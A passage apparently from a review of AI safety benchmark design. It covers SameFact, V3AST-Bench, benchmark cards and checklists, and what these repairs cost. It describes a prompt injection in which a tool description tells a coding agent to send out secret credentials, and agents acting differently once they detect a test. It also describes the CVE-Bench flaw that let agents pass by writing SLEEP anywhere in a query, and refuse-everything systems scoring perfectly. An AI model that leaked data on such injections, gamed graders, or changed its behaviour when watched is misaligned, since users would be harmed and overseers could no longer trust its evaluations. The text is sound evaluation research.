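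| Model | Allow or block | Act or stop | Free choice of next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |

When free to choose, GLM-4.7-Flash took the proposed action in 100% of the safe cases and 98.3% of the unsafe ones, almost the same as a baseline that always acts. Yet when asked whether to allow or block the action, it could often tell the cases apart. Designers who want to know how an agent will act therefore can't rely on a test of its judgement.

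SameFact doesn't report a trivial baseline, but a search for a few words might do well on part of it. In the published examples, a rule "excludes" a delivery in the unsafe version and "includes" it in the safe one, or a ledger has "no matching" entry in the first and a matching one in the second. Matched pairs remove cues from everything except the changed fact, but the wording of that fact can still follow a pattern. The designer could break the pattern by sometimes reversing the wording, for example with a safe version in which a list of banned recipients "excludes" the recipient.

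### Checking ability and hiding the test

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 212 risky tasks. Its threat model covers users who ask for something prohibited and attackers who plant instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file or a command's output. Programs check what happened, for example by looking in a server's log for a leaked password, so the verdict doesn't depend on a language model's rating.

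Each risky task has a harmless "capability twin" that requires much the same work. In one task, an agent has to look up how many errors a service had in the past week. The tool's description includes an instruction to send the agent's whole configuration with the query, including secret credentials. In the twin, the user asks the agent to send a public sample configuration. An agent that can't use the tool will fail the twin, so it doesn't get credit for safe behaviour when it doesn't leak the secrets.

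Feng and colleagues run each task and its twin four times. They score safety only on tasks whose twin the agent completed all four times, and count such a task as harmful if the agent caused the harm even once. If $E$ is the set of tasks that qualify,

$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks in } E \text{ with any harmful run}}{\text{number of tasks in } E}$$

An agent that does nothing fails every twin, so $E$ is empty and the agent gets no safety score. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of its qualifying tasks. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model running in the same software, passed only 51.9% of the twins and caused harm on 95.5% of its qualifying tasks. Its harm rate would have been about 50% if the benchmark had counted every task with a failed twin as safe.

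The twins have weaknesses. An agent may fail a twin because it refuses a harmless request, and the score doesn't distinguish this from inability. Agents that pass different twins are scored on different tasks. The twins are also less closely matched than the pairs in SameFact. In the example above, both the secrecy of the data and the source of the instruction change.

V3AST-Bench also removes hints that reveal the expected response, including signs of a test in variable names, mock files and service names, but keeps realistic evidence of the danger. An agent that detects a test may act more cautiously than it would in deployment, or take more risks if it infers that the test rewards finishing the task.

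Feng and colleagues don't report results from before and after they removed the hints, so their paper doesn't show how much this repair changed. SameFact offers indirect evidence. In one experiment, some prompts told the model that it was at a checkpoint, that its answer was only a decision, and that no tool would run. This raised the effect of the safety fact by 8.4 to 29.3 points in all six models, so details of presentation can change a safety score a great deal. But every prompt in that experiment also said that the agent was working in a mock sandbox, which is a strong hint that nothing real is at stake.

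### Do cards and checklists help?

Barrios and Barrios designed the Benchmark Card to show how much of a safety score could come from something other than the scene in a photograph. It has seven fields:

1. How well a simple classifier predicts the label from the image file alone, using properties such as size and format.
2. How well a model predicts the label from the request with the image removed.
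3. Whether some property of the files or the collection gives the label away.
4. How much a model's risk scores depend on the situation, such as the request, after allowing for the label.
5. How many models rank the unsafe scene as riskier more often than they label scenes correctly.
6. How well a threshold chosen without labels works when half of the scenes are unsafe and when only a tenth are.
7. Whether there is a smaller set on which the known cues no longer work.

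The table shows part of the card for three benchmarks.

| Field | MSSBench chat | VSCBench | HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best size rule | 82.3% | at most 51.3% | at most 56.1% |
| Best AUROC from the request alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.914 |
| Leak through the files | Yes | No | No |
| Models that rank better than they label | 12 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Controlled set | 88 pairs | None | 573 pairs |

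A reader can see that MSSBench chat has a problem with its files and that HoliSafe has one with its requests, both of which a single accuracy figure would hide. Barrios and Barrios also advise designers to publish the source and resolution of every image, which would let others look for cues that the card doesn't cover.

The evidence for the card comes from its inventors' own audit of finished benchmarks. The audit shows that the card can reveal faults, but not that designers who fill it in build better benchmarks. Four of the card's fields depend on the fourteen models that Barrios and Barrios used, so the results for those fields may change with newer models.

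The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (2025) has stronger evidence behind it because its creators used it to repair a test. According to Kang, one of its creators, it has 43 items based on 17 benchmarks. Ten items concern whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the intended ability, 20 concern whether the grader can recognise success, and 13 concern what designers should report. Under one reporting item in the checklist, which the UIUC Kang Lab publishes online, designers should include the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

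The checklist's creators applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven included tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or could not pass even with it. Seven had unreliable grading, and none met every reporting item. The creators then used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications.

In one of the attacks CVE-Bench tests, an agent sends a database a question with a command to pause if the answer is yes, so the delay reveals the answer. CVE-Bench checked only whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the agent could contact the server directly. Blocking this shortcut lowered success rates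 by 10%.

These are large improvements, but some of the people behind the checklist had also built CVE-Bench and knew it well. They didn't compare their results with those of a careful review done without the checklist. They based the checklist on 17 benchmarks, mainly ones that leading AI developers used between January 2024 and March 2025, so it may miss problems that arise in other tests. *Automating ML for Science* shows that other designers have since used the checklist. It also reports what their work still lacks, mainly a comparison with human researchers.

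The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues ends with a broader design checklist of 37 items. The items cover the risks a benchmark leaves out, how it measures severity and uncertainty, and how its scores relate to real use. The checklist also rates the effort each item takes, which is low for stating the excluded risks and high for involving the communities a harm affects.

One item tells designers to combine the results with how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

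$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. These rates look similar, but the second kind of request is almost three times as common. The estimated exposure is about one in 100,000 requests for self-harm and seven in 100,000 for hateful content. (The paper's figures for violence and sexual content don't match its own formula, so anyone who uses the method should redo the calculation.)

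Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The benchmark fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. The checklist can therefore find gaps in a published benchmark, but Yu and colleagues didn't fix those gaps and measure the effect.

None of the 37 items calls for a trivial baseline, which is a serious omission for a safety checklist. The main score on AIR 2024 is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, so a system that refuses everything would score 100%, and a designer could complete the checklist without testing such a system.

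### What the repairs cost

Controlled sets are often small. The full MSSBench chat set has 1,200 cases, while the corrected set has 176. If the cases were independent, a model with 80% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2 points on the full set and 6 on the corrected one. Barrios and Barrios say that the corrected set can't reliably separate commercial models that differ by up to 4.5 points. The ranking of their fourteen open models also changed between the two sets (rank correlation 0.71). Removing cues may explain some of the change, but with so few cases, some is probably noise.

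More realistic tests also take longer to build and run. V3AST-Bench needed 424 separate software environments, two for each risky task. Testing 51 combinations of models and agent software took 86,496 runs and about 4,763 hours of running time. A small research group may have to choose between a few realistic tasks and many simple ones.

As the difference between safe and unsafe items gets smaller, the correct label can become debatable. Two people checked 120 SameFact pairs, and both approved every aspect of 105 of them. The most common doubt was whether the changed fact made the action unsafe; both agreed that it did in 107 pairs. Most of their disagreements were between "pass" and "unclear", so these pairs may be ambiguous rather than wrong. A model that seems insensitive to a safety fact may sometimes have interpreted it differently.

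Deleting the items that a baseline solves can distort the test. In the invented example, the original filter gets only 70 questions wrong after the first rewrite: 40 forget questions without a listed name and 30 retain questions with one. If the designer kept only those 70, the filter would score zero, but a filter that did the opposite would score 100%, because the presence of a listed name would still determine every answer. The designer can avoid this by rewriting questions so that listed names appear in both classes.

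Using a model to select tasks can cause a similar problem. Feng and colleagues tested each task in V3AST-Bench on Qwen3.5-4B, running in a simple program called Mini-SWE-agent. They wanted the model to cause the harm in the risky task and complete the twin. If it didn't, they revised the pair or recorded a reason for keeping the pair as it was. In the final results, the same model and program had a harm rate of 97.7%, the highest of all 51 combinations. The small model may well be unsafe, but part of that figure comes from how the designers chose the tasks.

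Finally, real situations contain cues too, and a system that uses them isn't cheating. People who ask about someone usually give the person's name. If a share $w$ of real forget questions contain the name, a system's expected score is

$$w\,s_{\text{named}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{unnamed}}$$

The name filter in the example has $s_{\text{named}} = 1$ and $s_{\text{unnamed}} = 0$ on the first rewritten set. If 90% of real questions include the name, the filter will catch 90% of them, although it scored only 60% on the forget questions in the test. The company should publish the score for each type of question, so that anyone who knows the mix in their own service can work out what share the filter will catch. It will catch none of an attacker's questions if the attacker always leaves the name out.
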